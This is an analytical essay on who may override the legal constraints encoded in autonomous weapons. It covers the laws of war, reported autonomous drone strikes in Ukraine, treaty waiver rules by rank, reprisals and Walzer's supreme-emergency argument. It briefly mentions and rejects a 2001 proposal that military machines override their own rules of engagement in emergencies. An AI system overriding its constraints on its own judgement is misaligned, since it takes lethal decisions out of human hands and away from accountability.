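# Human responsibility for overriding legal constraints on autonomous weapons

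## What it means to override a legal constraint on a weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its makers can write encoded constraints into its software, which are rules that forbid or require an attack under stated conditions. For example, a constraint might block any strike on a hospital. Many proposed constraints come from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. A person overrides a constraint by letting the weapon carry out an attack that its software forbids. People also use "override" to mean stopping an attack that the software would allow.

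### The rules on attack

Three principles of the laws of war govern attacks, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out most fully. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive. Software can fairly easily compare a building with a list of protected sites, but a rule against "excessive"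 harm is much harder to encode, because someone has to weigh expected deaths against military gain and the treaty gives no scale for doing so.

Armed forces also work under rules of engagement, which are their own state's orders on when they may use force. These are often stricter than the law. For example, a headquarters may forbid every strike near a hospital, although the law would allow some. A state can change its rules of engagement whenever it likes, but it needs the agreement of other states to change a treaty.

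No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A United Nations review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted immediate negotiations on a binding text and called the outcome a missed opportunity. Until states agree on more specific rules, the general ones apply. States accepted this in 2019, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There is still disagreement over how much human involvement the general rules require.

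### Two attacks in Ukraine

Armed forces have probably used such weapons already. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reports an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched an area and attacked what it recognised. The operators had no video or radio link. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He said piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

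The claim rests on one man in the industry, Kokhanovskyy. He did not oversee the test himself, and nobody recorded the drones attacking, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. The unit inferred the cause of death from what it found later, during a counteroffensive in which other weapons could have killed the same men. It is also doubtful that the attack was the first of its kind. United Nations experts had already suggested that autonomous drones may have "hunted down" fighters in Libya, as Live Science reported in *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, though that case also lacks confirmed deaths. Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut flight as a one-off. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, and the government is discussing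 with manufacturers whether to loosen the ban.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times that the drone had chosen its own final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers inside the drones. The memory of the computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that operators set a course for the petrol station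 and that the software then picked an aim point, probably the propane tanks.

Three people died, and Nvidia has confirmed that the recovered part was one of its Jetson Orin modules. Officials and experts on one side of the war inferred that the drone was autonomous. The inference is fairly strong, but the reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and their article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, cautions that such technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, as Newsbeast reported in *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. People chose the petrol station, but if the software chose the tanks, the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the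 operators picked a category of target but no particular victim.

No one overrode anything in either case. The only limit Kokhanovskyy described on his drones was the edge of the search area. Neither weapon had a communications link, so an operator could not have permitted or prevented an attack after launch. Boulanin and colleagues list the ability to work without communications as a typical feature of autonomous weapons. When a weapon operates this way, a human can decide to depart from its programmed rules only before launch.

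### Four acts under one name

Writers on the subject use "override" for at least four different acts, and one example can show how they differ. A loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, is sent to destroy rocket launchers. It detects a column of launchers and fuel trucks parked beside a hospital. An encoded constraint blocks every attack within 200 metres of a hospital, so the drone keeps circling and alerts its operator to the block. The commander expects the column to leave at nightfall and wants it destroyed now.

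The commander might invoke a legal waiver, which is an exception written into a rule of the laws of war that a named authority may invoke. The Geneva Conventions contain something close to this for hospitals. A hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it, outside its medical work, for acts harmful to the other side, but only after a warning has gone unheeded. If the launcher crews direct their fire from the hospital roof, the commander can issue the warning, wait, and attack, though he must still weigh the danger to the patients. He has then followed the rule, because the exception is part of it. If the launchers are only in the street outside, he has no exception to invoke. He cannot rely on military necessity either, because that principle allows measures needed to defeat the enemy only if the laws of war do not forbid them, so it cannot cancel a prohibition such as the one on disproportionate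 attacks.

Relaxing the rules of engagement is different from overriding the law. Suppose the staff evacuated the hospital last week and the strike would only break some windows. The laws of war would then allow an attack on the column, but a standing order against strikes near hospitals, which engineers programmed into the munition, would still prevent it. The headquarters that gave the order can lift it. Ukraine's talks with its drone makers concern this kind of change, since the ban on autonomous final targeting is the government's own policy.

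The commander breaks the law if he orders the strike when the wards are full and he expects burning fuel to reach them and kill far more patients than destroying the column could justify. Entering a password or getting a countersignature doesn't make the order lawful. Any defence he has is moral, of the sort the philosopher Michael Walzer calls supreme emergency, in which a political community may break the laws of war to avert an imminent and sufficiently grave catastrophe. A column of launchers would rarely pose a threat that serious.

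Switching off the encoded constraint is a technical act that does not by itself determine whether an attack is lawful. The 200-metre rule is in one respect stricter than the law, which sets no fixed distance. A small warhead at 180 metres might endanger nobody in the hospital, and an operator could then disable the rule for that strike without breaking the law. Constraints can also be looser than the law. If the software protects only the hospitals on a pre-war list, it will let the munition strike beside a school where surgeons now operate, and the attack may be unlawful even though every constraint was in force.

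A weapon's software can prohibit more than the law does, as a test case from the best-known override design shows. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, the roboticists Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) re-enacted a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. Their prototype displayed both an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. Arkin and colleagues take the laws of war to require this prohibition. But the treaties on cultural property forbid attacks directed against the property itself, and they cover sites of real importance to a people's heritage, which an ordinary cemetery may not be. A ban on firing at anyone nearby goes further. Arkin and colleagues say that their constraints are a proof of concept and may not capture everything a battlefield requires.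 When the software blocks an attack, there is therefore reason to suspect that the attack would be unlawful, but a person still has to find out whether it would be.

### Firing and stopping

An override to fire lets a weapon attack even though an encoded constraint forbids it. An override to stop prevents an attack that the weapon's software would allow. Arkin and colleagues would require coded authorisation from two separate people for an override to fire. They would let a single operator at the console stop an attack without first reading any explanation, and they compare this to an emergency stop.

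The law supports this asymmetry. The rules on attack limit what a commander may strike and how, but they do not oblige him to attack a target merely because it is lawful. An operator who calls the munition away from the column has broken none of them, even if the strike would have been legal. Sometimes he is obliged to call it away, since the principle of precautions requires people to cancel an attack once they see that it would be unlawful. An override to fire may remove the only safeguard against an unlawful killing. The operator therefore needs a reason to think that the constraint is mistaken or stricter than the law, or that a legal exception applies. Without one, he is proposing to break the law and has to justify that.

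Stopping an attack can still be wrong for other reasons. The operator may be disobeying an order, and launchers that survive may fire on a town the next morning. In the design by Arkin and colleagues, the weapon attacks only when the mission's rules of engagement oblige it to, so an operator who stops it is neglecting obligations of the mission, which the interface lists. He answers to his superiors for that, but the laws of war require no special justification.

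### Who may override

Arkin and colleagues also take the position that frames the debate, which is that the software should obey the laws of war whatever the consequences. Departing from those laws is "the province of a human commander or statesman", whom the machine must first warn of the consequences. In their design, an ethical governor blocks forbidden attacks, and a responsibility advisor delivers the warning and records that the humans accept responsibility. Once humans override the block, Arkin and colleagues regard the machine as an extension of the soldier, no longer as an autonomous robot, and hold the people who gave the order responsible for what it does.

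They are firm that the machine should never have the authority to override the laws of war, but they are less sure about humans. On their reading of Walzer, a way for humans to override those laws "may perhaps be appropriate", yet they generally advise against using one. They add that it may be wiser to leave it out of the weapon altogether, so that operators have no opportunity to break the law and the system can err only by not firing. A commander bent on a massacre could not override the constraints on such a weapon. But the weapon would also block lawful attacks wherever its constraints were stricter than the law, and a government would be unable to use it in a true supreme emergency.

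If someone may override a legal constraint, we must still decide who. "Commander or statesman" suggests a person with a wide view of the war and public duties to match. But for the override mechanism, Arkin and colleagues name the operator and his immediate superior as the ideal pair, and those could be two junior soldiers in the same vehicle. The operator can see the hospital but has no standing to decide for the nation, while a head of government can judge whether the nation faces catastrophe but may know nothing about the hospital.

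The social scientist Perri 6 supposed in 2001 that military machines would carry programmed rules of engagement and override them in certain emergencies. Arkin and colleagues reject this because it leaves open who is responsible when the machine does so. How far the law supports them depends on a disagreement that Boulanin and colleagues describe. Some states and experts read the laws of war as concerned only with effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On this reading, it would be hard to exclude on legal grounds software that recognised a mistaken constraint more reliably than an officer could, though there would still be no reason to let it choose an unlawful attack. Others hold that the law also requires people to make the evaluations and judgements themselves, however good the software becomes.

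## When the laws of war allow their own limits to be waived, and by whom

Under the laws of war, a commander may never waive a limit solely because he needs to carry out an attack, although he will usually argue this need when his weapon blocks one. Some rules contain an exception for military necessity, but most do not, and only a few of the exceptions specify which officer may invoke them.

### Why necessity is no general licence

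The usual definition of military necessity goes back to the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, known as the Lieber Code. The jurist Francis Lieber drafted the code, and Abraham Lincoln's government issued it in April 1863, during the American Civil War. Article 14 limits military necessity to measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and that the law and usages of war also permit. Even if an officer could prove that poisoning a well was the only way to win a battle, it would be unlawful, because under Article 16 necessity cannot justify poison, torture to extort confessions, or the wanton devastation of a district.

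The code was in places looser than this definition suggests. Article 60 permitted a commander "in great straits" to order his troops to give no quarter, which means killing enemies who try to surrender, if taking prisoners would make it impossible to save his own force. The law therefore let the commander waive the protection of men who had stopped fighting. The Hague Regulations of 1907, an annex to a treaty on land warfare, forbid commanders to declare that they will give no quarter, with no such exception.

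German jurists of the late nineteenth century defended a much broader idea called Kriegsraison. Their maxim, "Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier", means roughly that the necessities of war take precedence over its customs. A commander could set aside any rule if he saw no other way to escape extreme danger or achieve the purpose of the war. Lieber, by contrast, had defined military necessity to include only lawful measures. The problem with the German view is that the commander who wants to break a rule also judges whether he needs to, so the rule can't restrain him if he strongly wants to break it.

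An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine in the Hostage case (1947–48). The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces much of the judgment. The leading defendant, Wilhelm List, had commanded the German forces occupying Greece and Yugoslavia. He had too few troops to control the resistance, and the High Command refused his repeated requests for more and demanded harsher measures against the population. List protested, but he never condemned the reprisal killings of thousands of innocent people that his subordinates reported to him. The judges accepted that the occupying forces were too weak, but held that an occupier in this position could limit its operations or leave the country, and had to follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war".

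The same judges acquitted another general, Lothar Rendulic, on a charge for which he too pleaded necessity. In late 1944 he was retreating from Finland into northern Norway with Soviet troops in pursuit. He had just lost his four best mountain divisions, about half the army's strength. He removed most of the people of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports so that the enemy could not use them. The pursuit never came on the scale he expected, and in hindsight the judges thought the danger had not existed. But Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations forbids the destruction of enemy property except where the necessities of war urgently require it. Because of that exception, the judges asked only whether Rendulic could honestly have concluded, from what he knew then, that it applied, and they found that he could.

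The tribunal held that the Hague prohibitions override even the most urgent military necessity unless the regulations themselves provide otherwise, so the wording of each rule mattered more than the danger each general faced. It said that Articles 46, 47 and 50, which protect the lives and property of people under occupation and forbid pillage and collective punishment, contain no such exception. The judges also believed that custom allowed an occupier to shoot hostages as a last resort, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949 later forbade reprisals against civilians in occupied territory.

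The general law of state responsibility allows a state to plead necessity for breaching an obligation, unless that obligation excludes the plea explicitly or by implication. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, sets out the plea in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of other states or of the international community. The commission explains in its commentary that some treaties on armed conflict exclude the plea expressly. Others were plainly meant for times of peril, so the exclusion follows from their purpose.

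According to the commentary, the plea should also be refused because states already took military necessity into account when they wrote the laws of war, putting exceptions into some rules and not others. A commander who invokes necessity to override a rule that has no exception is counting it twice.

Under Article 26, no excuse in the commission's articles covers a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to depart from it. The commission's commentary lists the bans on genocide, crimes against humanity and torture among the clear cases, and elsewhere suggests treating the basic rules of the laws of war as peremptory too. A state may use force to resist an invasion, but the commission states that self-defence does not excuse breaches of the laws of war in the fighting that follows.

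### Churches, museums and the rank of the officer

Treaties on cultural property are the clearest case of states specifying which officer may waive a rule. Suppose an enemy artillery observer directs fire from the tower of a medieval church, and a loitering munition has an encoded constraint against attacking churches. Who may lawfully lift that constraint depends on which treaties the attacking state has joined and what kind of protection the church has.

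Article 4 of the 1954 Hague *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* forbids attacks on cultural property and any use of it that exposes it to damage. Under the article's second paragraph, states may waive these duties "only in cases where military necessity imperatively requires such a waiver". The paragraph doesn't specify who must make the decision or define "imperatively", so a lieutenant near a protected church could decide. The waiver does not extend to the article's bans on looting and reprisals against cultural property.

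The convention gives special protection to a small number of refuges for works of art and to monuments of very great importance. States enter these in an international register, and the sites must normally be well away from industrial centres and important military targets. Under Article 11(2), a state may withdraw their immunity only in exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity, and only while that necessity lasts. Only an officer commanding a division or a larger force can establish this necessity. A division usually has ten thousand soldiers or more, so the decision falls to a general. He must notify the enemy a reasonable time in advance if circumstances permit, and his side must send written reasons to the Commissioner-General for cultural property, who oversees the convention during the war.

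Another paragraph of Article 11 does not require a decision by any particular officer. If the enemy misuses a specially protected site, the other side no longer has to respect its immunity while the misuse continues, but whenever possible it must first ask the enemy to stop. If the observer is in a church on the register, the attacker would probably rely on this paragraph and would not need the general's decision.

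In 1999 states tightened these rules in a Second Protocol (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954*, 2017). For ordinary cultural property, Article 6 keeps the waiver for imperative necessity, but an attacker may use it only if the property has become a military objective through its function and no feasible alternative offers a similar military advantage. In the example, the commander would have to consider whether he could instead hit the guns that the observer directs or screen the tower with smoke. An officer commanding at least a battalion, usually several hundred soldiers, must make the decision and give an effective warning whenever circumstances permit.

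A commander of a smaller force may invoke the waiver "where circumstances do not permit otherwise". A lieutenant could do so if his platoon were under fire from the guns and he had lost radio contact with headquarters. He would be exempt from the treaty's rank requirement, but would still have to establish that the tower is a military objective and that he has no feasible alternative.

The protocol's version is hardly a waiver. The general rules on attack already let a commander strike a building that has become a military objective, if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Article 6 adds conditions to that permission. It doesn't let him attack a church that the enemy has not put to military use, whatever he might gain.

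Article 6 also creates a difficulty for autonomous weapons, because the commander may invoke the waiver only "when and for as long as" the church serves as a military objective. If a battalion commander authorises the strike and the observer climbs down while the munition is in the air, the attack loses its legal basis, and Article 7 requires the attacker to cancel it once it becomes apparent that the church is again protected. Nobody can relay this change to a weapon that has no communications link. A commander who wants to use the waiver in advance therefore needs a weapon that can reliably detect the change itself, or one he can still recall.

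The protocol created a status called enhanced protection, which an international committee grants to heritage of the greatest importance to humanity. Military necessity alone cannot lift it. Under Article 13, a site loses this protection only if the committee suspends or cancels it, or if someone's use of the site makes it a military objective. Even after such use, an attack must be the only feasible way to end it, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions to limit the damage. The order to attack must come from "the highest operational level of command". The protocol does not define this phrase, but it suggests a senior military headquarters rather than a cabinet. The attacker must also warn the opposing forces and give them reasonable time to stop.

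The senior order, the warning and the waiting time are not required when immediate self-defence makes them impossible. The attack must still be the only feasible means, and the precautions still apply. It is unclear how this exception would work for an unmanned weapon. Soldiers pinned down by fire from a listed temple need to defend themselves. When a drone comes under fire from the same temple, nobody on its own side is in danger, and its operator can often withdraw it. Destroying the temple to save the drone would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exception.

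### Reprisals

A reprisal is an act normally forbidden by the laws of war that a state commits to make an enemy stop violating them. Its justification is the enemy's violation, not military need. In July 1863, after the Confederacy threatened to enslave or kill captured Black soldiers, Lincoln ordered his forces to execute a Confederate soldier for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. The Lieber Code allowed such retaliation only after careful inquiry into what had happened, and never as mere revenge.

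Lindsay Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, sets out the conditions that custom now imposes on reprisals. The enemy must already have broken the law, and the reprisal must aim to make it comply. The state must first exhaust other ways of obtaining compliance, give reasonable notice, and announce the act as a reprisal. The reprisal must be proportionate to the original violation and must stop once the enemy complies. A government must authorise it.

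Sources differ slightly on who may order a reprisal. Rule 145 of the customary rules compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) subjects reprisals to "stringent conditions", according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, and the ICRC includes a decision at the highest level of government among them. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called for a decision at the highest political or military level, and the Practical Guide quotes its conclusion that local commanders may not decide. Under either version, neither an operator at a console nor his battalion commander has the power to order a reprisal.

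There are practical reasons to reserve the decision for people at the top. A lieutenant whose village has just come under attack doesn't know whether the enemy leadership ordered the attack or a unit disobeyed its orders. He cannot issue a formal warning to the enemy government or judge whether diplomacy might still work. If the reprisal provokes another one, the whole country suffers the consequences. Moir observes that reprisals tend to fall on people who had no part in the original violation and often lead to a cycle of further breaches.

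States have therefore banned reprisals against one kind of target after another. In 1929 they protected prisoners of war, which would have ruled out Lincoln's order. In 1949 they added the wounded, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory, and in 1954 cultural property. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 added all civilians and civilian objects, the natural environment, objects civilians need to survive, and installations such as dams and nuclear power stations. A state that accepts all these bans can direct reprisals only at lawful military targets. Moir concludes that it could do so only by using an otherwise unlawful weapon, or a lawful weapon in an unlawful way. It could not use chemical weapons, for example, because they are prohibited under any circumstances.

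When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it attached a reservation, which *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, the United Kingdom claims a right to take measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid, for the sole purpose of making the enemy stop. The enemy must first have ignored a formal warning, and the decision must then come from "the highest level of government". The measures must not be disproportionate, must end when the violations end, and must not breach the Geneva Conventions. The government told Parliament that the statement reserved its right to threaten reprisals if an enemy attacked British civilians, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of debates.

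This reservation comes closest in current state practice to an authority to lift the ban on attacking civilians, and the United Kingdom gives that authority to the government alone. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer statements. Germany and Italy, for example, said they would respond to serious violations with all means permitted by international law, which leaves open whether the law permits reprisals against civilians.

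The dispute over *Kupreškić* concerns this point. A treaty ban binds only the states that accept it, but a customary rule can also bind states that have not joined the protocol or have made a reservation to it. The tribunal, which was trying Bosnian Croats for a 1993 attack on Muslim villagers, declared that customary law now forbids reprisals against civilians in every armed conflict. The judges conceded that little consistent state practice supported such a rule, but they thought the demands of humanity and the public conscience could establish it where states had shown that they believed it was law.

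Critics found this unpersuasive. Christopher Greenwood pointed out that both parties to the conflict had already accepted the protocol without reservations, so the judges did not need to decide what custom required. The victims were also in the hands of enemy forces, and the Fourth Geneva Convention already protected them from reprisals. The United Kingdom, in its military manual, calls the court's reasoning "unconvincing" and rejects its conclusion. The ICRC takes a middle position in its Rule 146, finding it equally difficult to say that a customary ban has fully formed or that a right to such reprisals survives.

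Moir accepts much of the criticism but thinks the conclusion is probably right. In the 1977 vote on the article protecting civilians, 77 of the 94 participating states voted in favour and only France voted against. The protocol now has 174 parties. He also relies on Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which forbids violence against people taking no active part in hostilities "at any time and in any place whatsoever". States wrote it for civil wars, but the International Court of Justice has treated it as a minimum standard for all conflicts. It would be strange if a state could bomb foreign civilians in reprisal but not its own.

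This is a good argument, although lawyers still disagree about whether common Article 3 governs attacks on people who are not yet in the attacker's hands. Moir thinks the United States and the United Kingdom have objected too consistently for a customary ban to bind them. For most states, then, a constraint against attacking civilians has no exception for reprisals. Those two governments can still claim one, but its legal basis is contested and only their highest authorities can decide to use it.

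### What the Court left open in 1996

The International Court of Justice came closest to recognising an exception for national survival in its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The United Nations General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that their threat or use would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but it could not conclude definitively whether either would be lawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

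The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui carried it with his casting vote. The seven opponents had different reasons. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma held that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, so they objected to leaving open the possibility of an exception. Vice-President Schwebel thought that some uses could be lawful. The vote is therefore weak evidence for any general right to break the laws of war to survive.

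The paragraph also has two possible meanings. On a narrow reading, the Court did not know enough about the weapons to rule out a use that complied with the laws of war, such as a small warhead against warships far from land. On a broad reading, a state about to perish might be allowed to use them even though this would kill civilians in breach of those laws. Other parts of the opinion favour the narrow reading. The Court said that a state acting in self-defence must still obey the laws of war, and described the fundamental rules on protecting civilians as "intransgressible". The International Law Commission's later view that self-defence does not excuse breaches of the laws of war also counts against the broad reading.

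Even the broad reading would hardly help a commander whose weapon is blocked from firing. The Court was asked about nuclear weapons, did not declare any use of them lawful, and did not say who could decide that a state's survival was at stake. The moral argument for breaking the law in such an emergency is a separate matter.

### Does graver mean higher?

The table sets out who may lift each limit and when. It includes another British statement from 1998, on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The First Additional Protocol gives these installations special protection, but the United Kingdom said it could not treat that protection as absolute.

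| Rule | Who may waive it | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on destroying enemy property (Hague Regulations 1907, Article 23(g)) | No rank named | The necessities of war urgently require it |
| General protection of cultural property (1954 Convention, Article 4(2)) | No rank named | Military necessity imperatively requires it |
| General protection of cultural property (1999 Second Protocol, Article 6) | Commander of a battalion or larger force; a smaller force if circumstances permit nothing else | For an attack, the property is a military objective and no feasible alternative exists; warning when possible |
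| Special protection of cultural property (1954 Convention, Article 11(2)) | Commander of a division or larger force | Exceptional and unavoidable necessity; advance notice when possible; written reasons |
| Enhanced protection of cultural property (1999 Second Protocol, Article 13) | Highest operational level of command, unless immediate self-defence prevents this | Misuse has made the site a military objective; attack is the only feasible way to end it; precautions; warning and time to comply unless self-defence prevents them |
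| Protection of dams, dykes and nuclear power stations (United Kingdom's statement) | A high level of command | All due precautions against severe civilian losses |
| Rules open to belligerent reprisal | Highest level of government; *Kupreškić* also allows the highest military level | Prior enemy breach, warning, last resort, proportionality, end on compliance |
| Ban on attacking civilians, as a reprisal (United Kingdom's reservation) | Highest level of the British government | Serious and deliberate enemy attacks, and a formal warning ignored; legal basis contested |
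| Limits on nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence (1996 opinion) | Nobody named | The Court reached no conclusion on lawfulness |

The cultural property treaties suggest that graver waivers belong to higher authority. A battalion can make the decision for less important sites, but more important ones require a division or the highest operational command. Decisions about reprisals belong to the government rather than to commanders in the field. The United Kingdom similarly required a high level of command to approve attacks on dams and the highest level of government to approve reprisals.

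Other rules do not specify who must decide. The Hague Regulations name no officer who must approve the destruction of property, and Rendulic devastated a province on his own judgement as an army commander. The Geneva Conventions require a warning before an attack on a hospital that the enemy misuses, but not that an officer of any particular rank decide it has lost its protection. A captain could make that decision, whereas the Second Protocol normally requires a battalion commander to approve an attack on a museum. The rule of proportionality does not require a more senior officer to approve an attack that may kill fifty civilians than one that may kill two. Many armed forces set such levels of approval in their rules of engagement, but the treaties do not require them to.

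The rank required to grant a waiver seems to depend more on the kind of judgement involved than on the number of lives at stake. To decide whether an alternative exists, an officer needs to know what other weapons and units are available, and a battalion commander knows more about this than a platoon leader. A decision on reprisals requires knowledge of the enemy's policy and the power to negotiate. The knowledge and powers a decision requires are a better guide to who should authorise an override than seniority alone, since a distant general may know less than a captain about whether a tower is still in use. The exceptions for urgency are consistent with this, since states were willing to let a junior officer decide when waiting would lead to deaths, but kept the substantive conditions in place.

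Nobody can waive the legal limits on many of the gravest acts. The International Court of Justice called it a cardinal principle that states "must never make civilians the object of attack", as Moir quotes it, and the rule has no exception for military necessity. It does not cover civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, but a commander cannot remove their protection by declaring an emergency. The proportionality rule cannot be waived either, because applying it already involves weighing military advantage against civilian harm. No commander, however senior, can waive the bans on torturing or killing prisoners and on refusing quarter.

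## The moral case for breaking the laws of war in a supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that a political leader may have to order an attack on civilians if the community faces destruction, even though the laws of war forbid such attacks. His argument is moral, so it does not settle the legal question about national survival that the International Court of Justice left open in 1996.

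### Four positions on the rules

Walzer distinguishes four positions on what a country should do if it can win a just war only by breaking the rules. The first is to drop the rules whenever they stand in the way of victory. Mao Zedong held this view and mocked the "asinine ethics" of the Duke of Sung, a Chinese ruler who lost a battle in the seventh century BC because he refused to attack an army while it was crossing a river. The second is a sliding scale, which allows a side to break more rules the more just its cause is. The third is absolutism, which requires keeping the rules whatever happens. Walzer holds the fourth, which stops just short of absolutism. He thinks leaders should keep the rules until a catastrophe is imminent and only then override them.

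He finds a hint of the sliding scale in a remark by the philosopher John Rawls, though he doubts that Rawls meant it that way. He objects that soldiers usually believe in their cause, so almost any army could use the scale to excuse itself. Soldiers could also wear the rules down a little at a time without ever feeling that they had committed a crime, whereas a leader who keeps to the rules until the last moment can hardly fail to notice that he is about to break them.

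Arkin and colleagues assign the absolutist position to their robot and Walzer's own position to the humans who command it. This division between machines and humans is the roboticists' idea, since Walzer presented the positions as alternatives for the same people to choose among. If an enemy were about to overrun the robot's country, the robot would still not attack civilians unless people intervened.

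### The conditions for overriding

Walzer's argument begins with the rights of civilians. They have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, and even soldiers with a good cause must respect it. The ordinary dangers of war do not override this right. Every battle is a crisis for the people in it, but the rules already take that into account, and they would be worthless if soldiers could break them in every crisis.

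A supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. People at war often argue from imminence alone. The British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that no treaty would prevent the bombing of cities, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer replies that we often expect people to risk death rather than kill the innocent. Similarly, a government must accept losing some territory or paying heavy damages rather than massacre civilians. Enslavement or extermination would be horrifying enough to meet the second condition. Walzer's standard is Nazism, which he regards as a threat to "everything decent in our lives". He is less clear about a country that would lose its independence while most of its people survived, since he also counts the freedom of political communities among the highest values.

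Even a danger of this kind does not permit attacks on the innocent while other ways of fighting and winning remain. If none remain, Walzer thinks the leader's position gives him a reason to act, because he could sacrifice himself to uphold the moral law but has no right to sacrifice his fellow citizens. Nazi Germany threatened most of Europe, and Walzer extends the argument to a threat against a single nation only with "hesitation and worry".

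Walzer's last premise separates him from a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences and would say that a leader who calculated correctly had done nothing wrong. Walzer holds that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", so the leader has committed murder even though he did what he had to do.

### The bombing of German cities

Britain's air campaign against Germany is Walzer's main example. In June 1940, British orders still required bomber crews to identify their targets and prohibited indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews were told to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they were to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended targeting working-class districts and calculated that bombing could make a third of the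 German population homeless by 1943.

After France fell in the summer of 1940, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was Britain's only means of striking Germany itself. Its aircraft could fly effectively only at night and could not find small targets. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all planes sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Crews who aimed at a factory would mostly have hit the city around it, so Walzer thinks it would have been dishonest to call the civilian deaths a side effect.

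Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He says that, had he been in power, he would have ordered the bombing of cities if the chance of ever defeating Germany would have fallen sharply without it. Much depends on that condition, and he admits that he cannot put figures on it. The bombers so often missed by miles that they were not an obvious means of stopping Hitler, and some in the military pressed to use them to support troops instead. Walzer also concedes that a leader could win the wager and never learn whether the crime had been necessary.

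Walzer rejects the other reasons people gave at the time. The raids were not a proper reprisal, because Churchill was not trying to make the Germans stop, and he declared that Londoners would vote against a mutual ban on bombing cities. The public did not clearly demand revenge either. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in some rural northern areas that had barely been bombed wanted reprisal raids, but only 45 per cent in central London did. Some people found the bombing easier to accept because the victims were German. Walzer asks whether they would have accepted the deliberate slaughter of French civilians, who had the same right not to be attacked.

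Walzer dates the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. In July 1942 Churchill observed that German losses in Russia, together with American manpower and munitions, had opened other ways to win, yet he wanted the bombing to continue and grow. Walzer thinks it should have stopped then, when Britain had been aiming explicitly at built-up areas for only a few months. It went on until the spring of 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the justification had lapsed. He puts the total at some 300,000 Germans killed, most of them civilians. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from February 1942, argued that the raids would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer replies that a quicker victory is not a good enough reason to slaughter innocent people.

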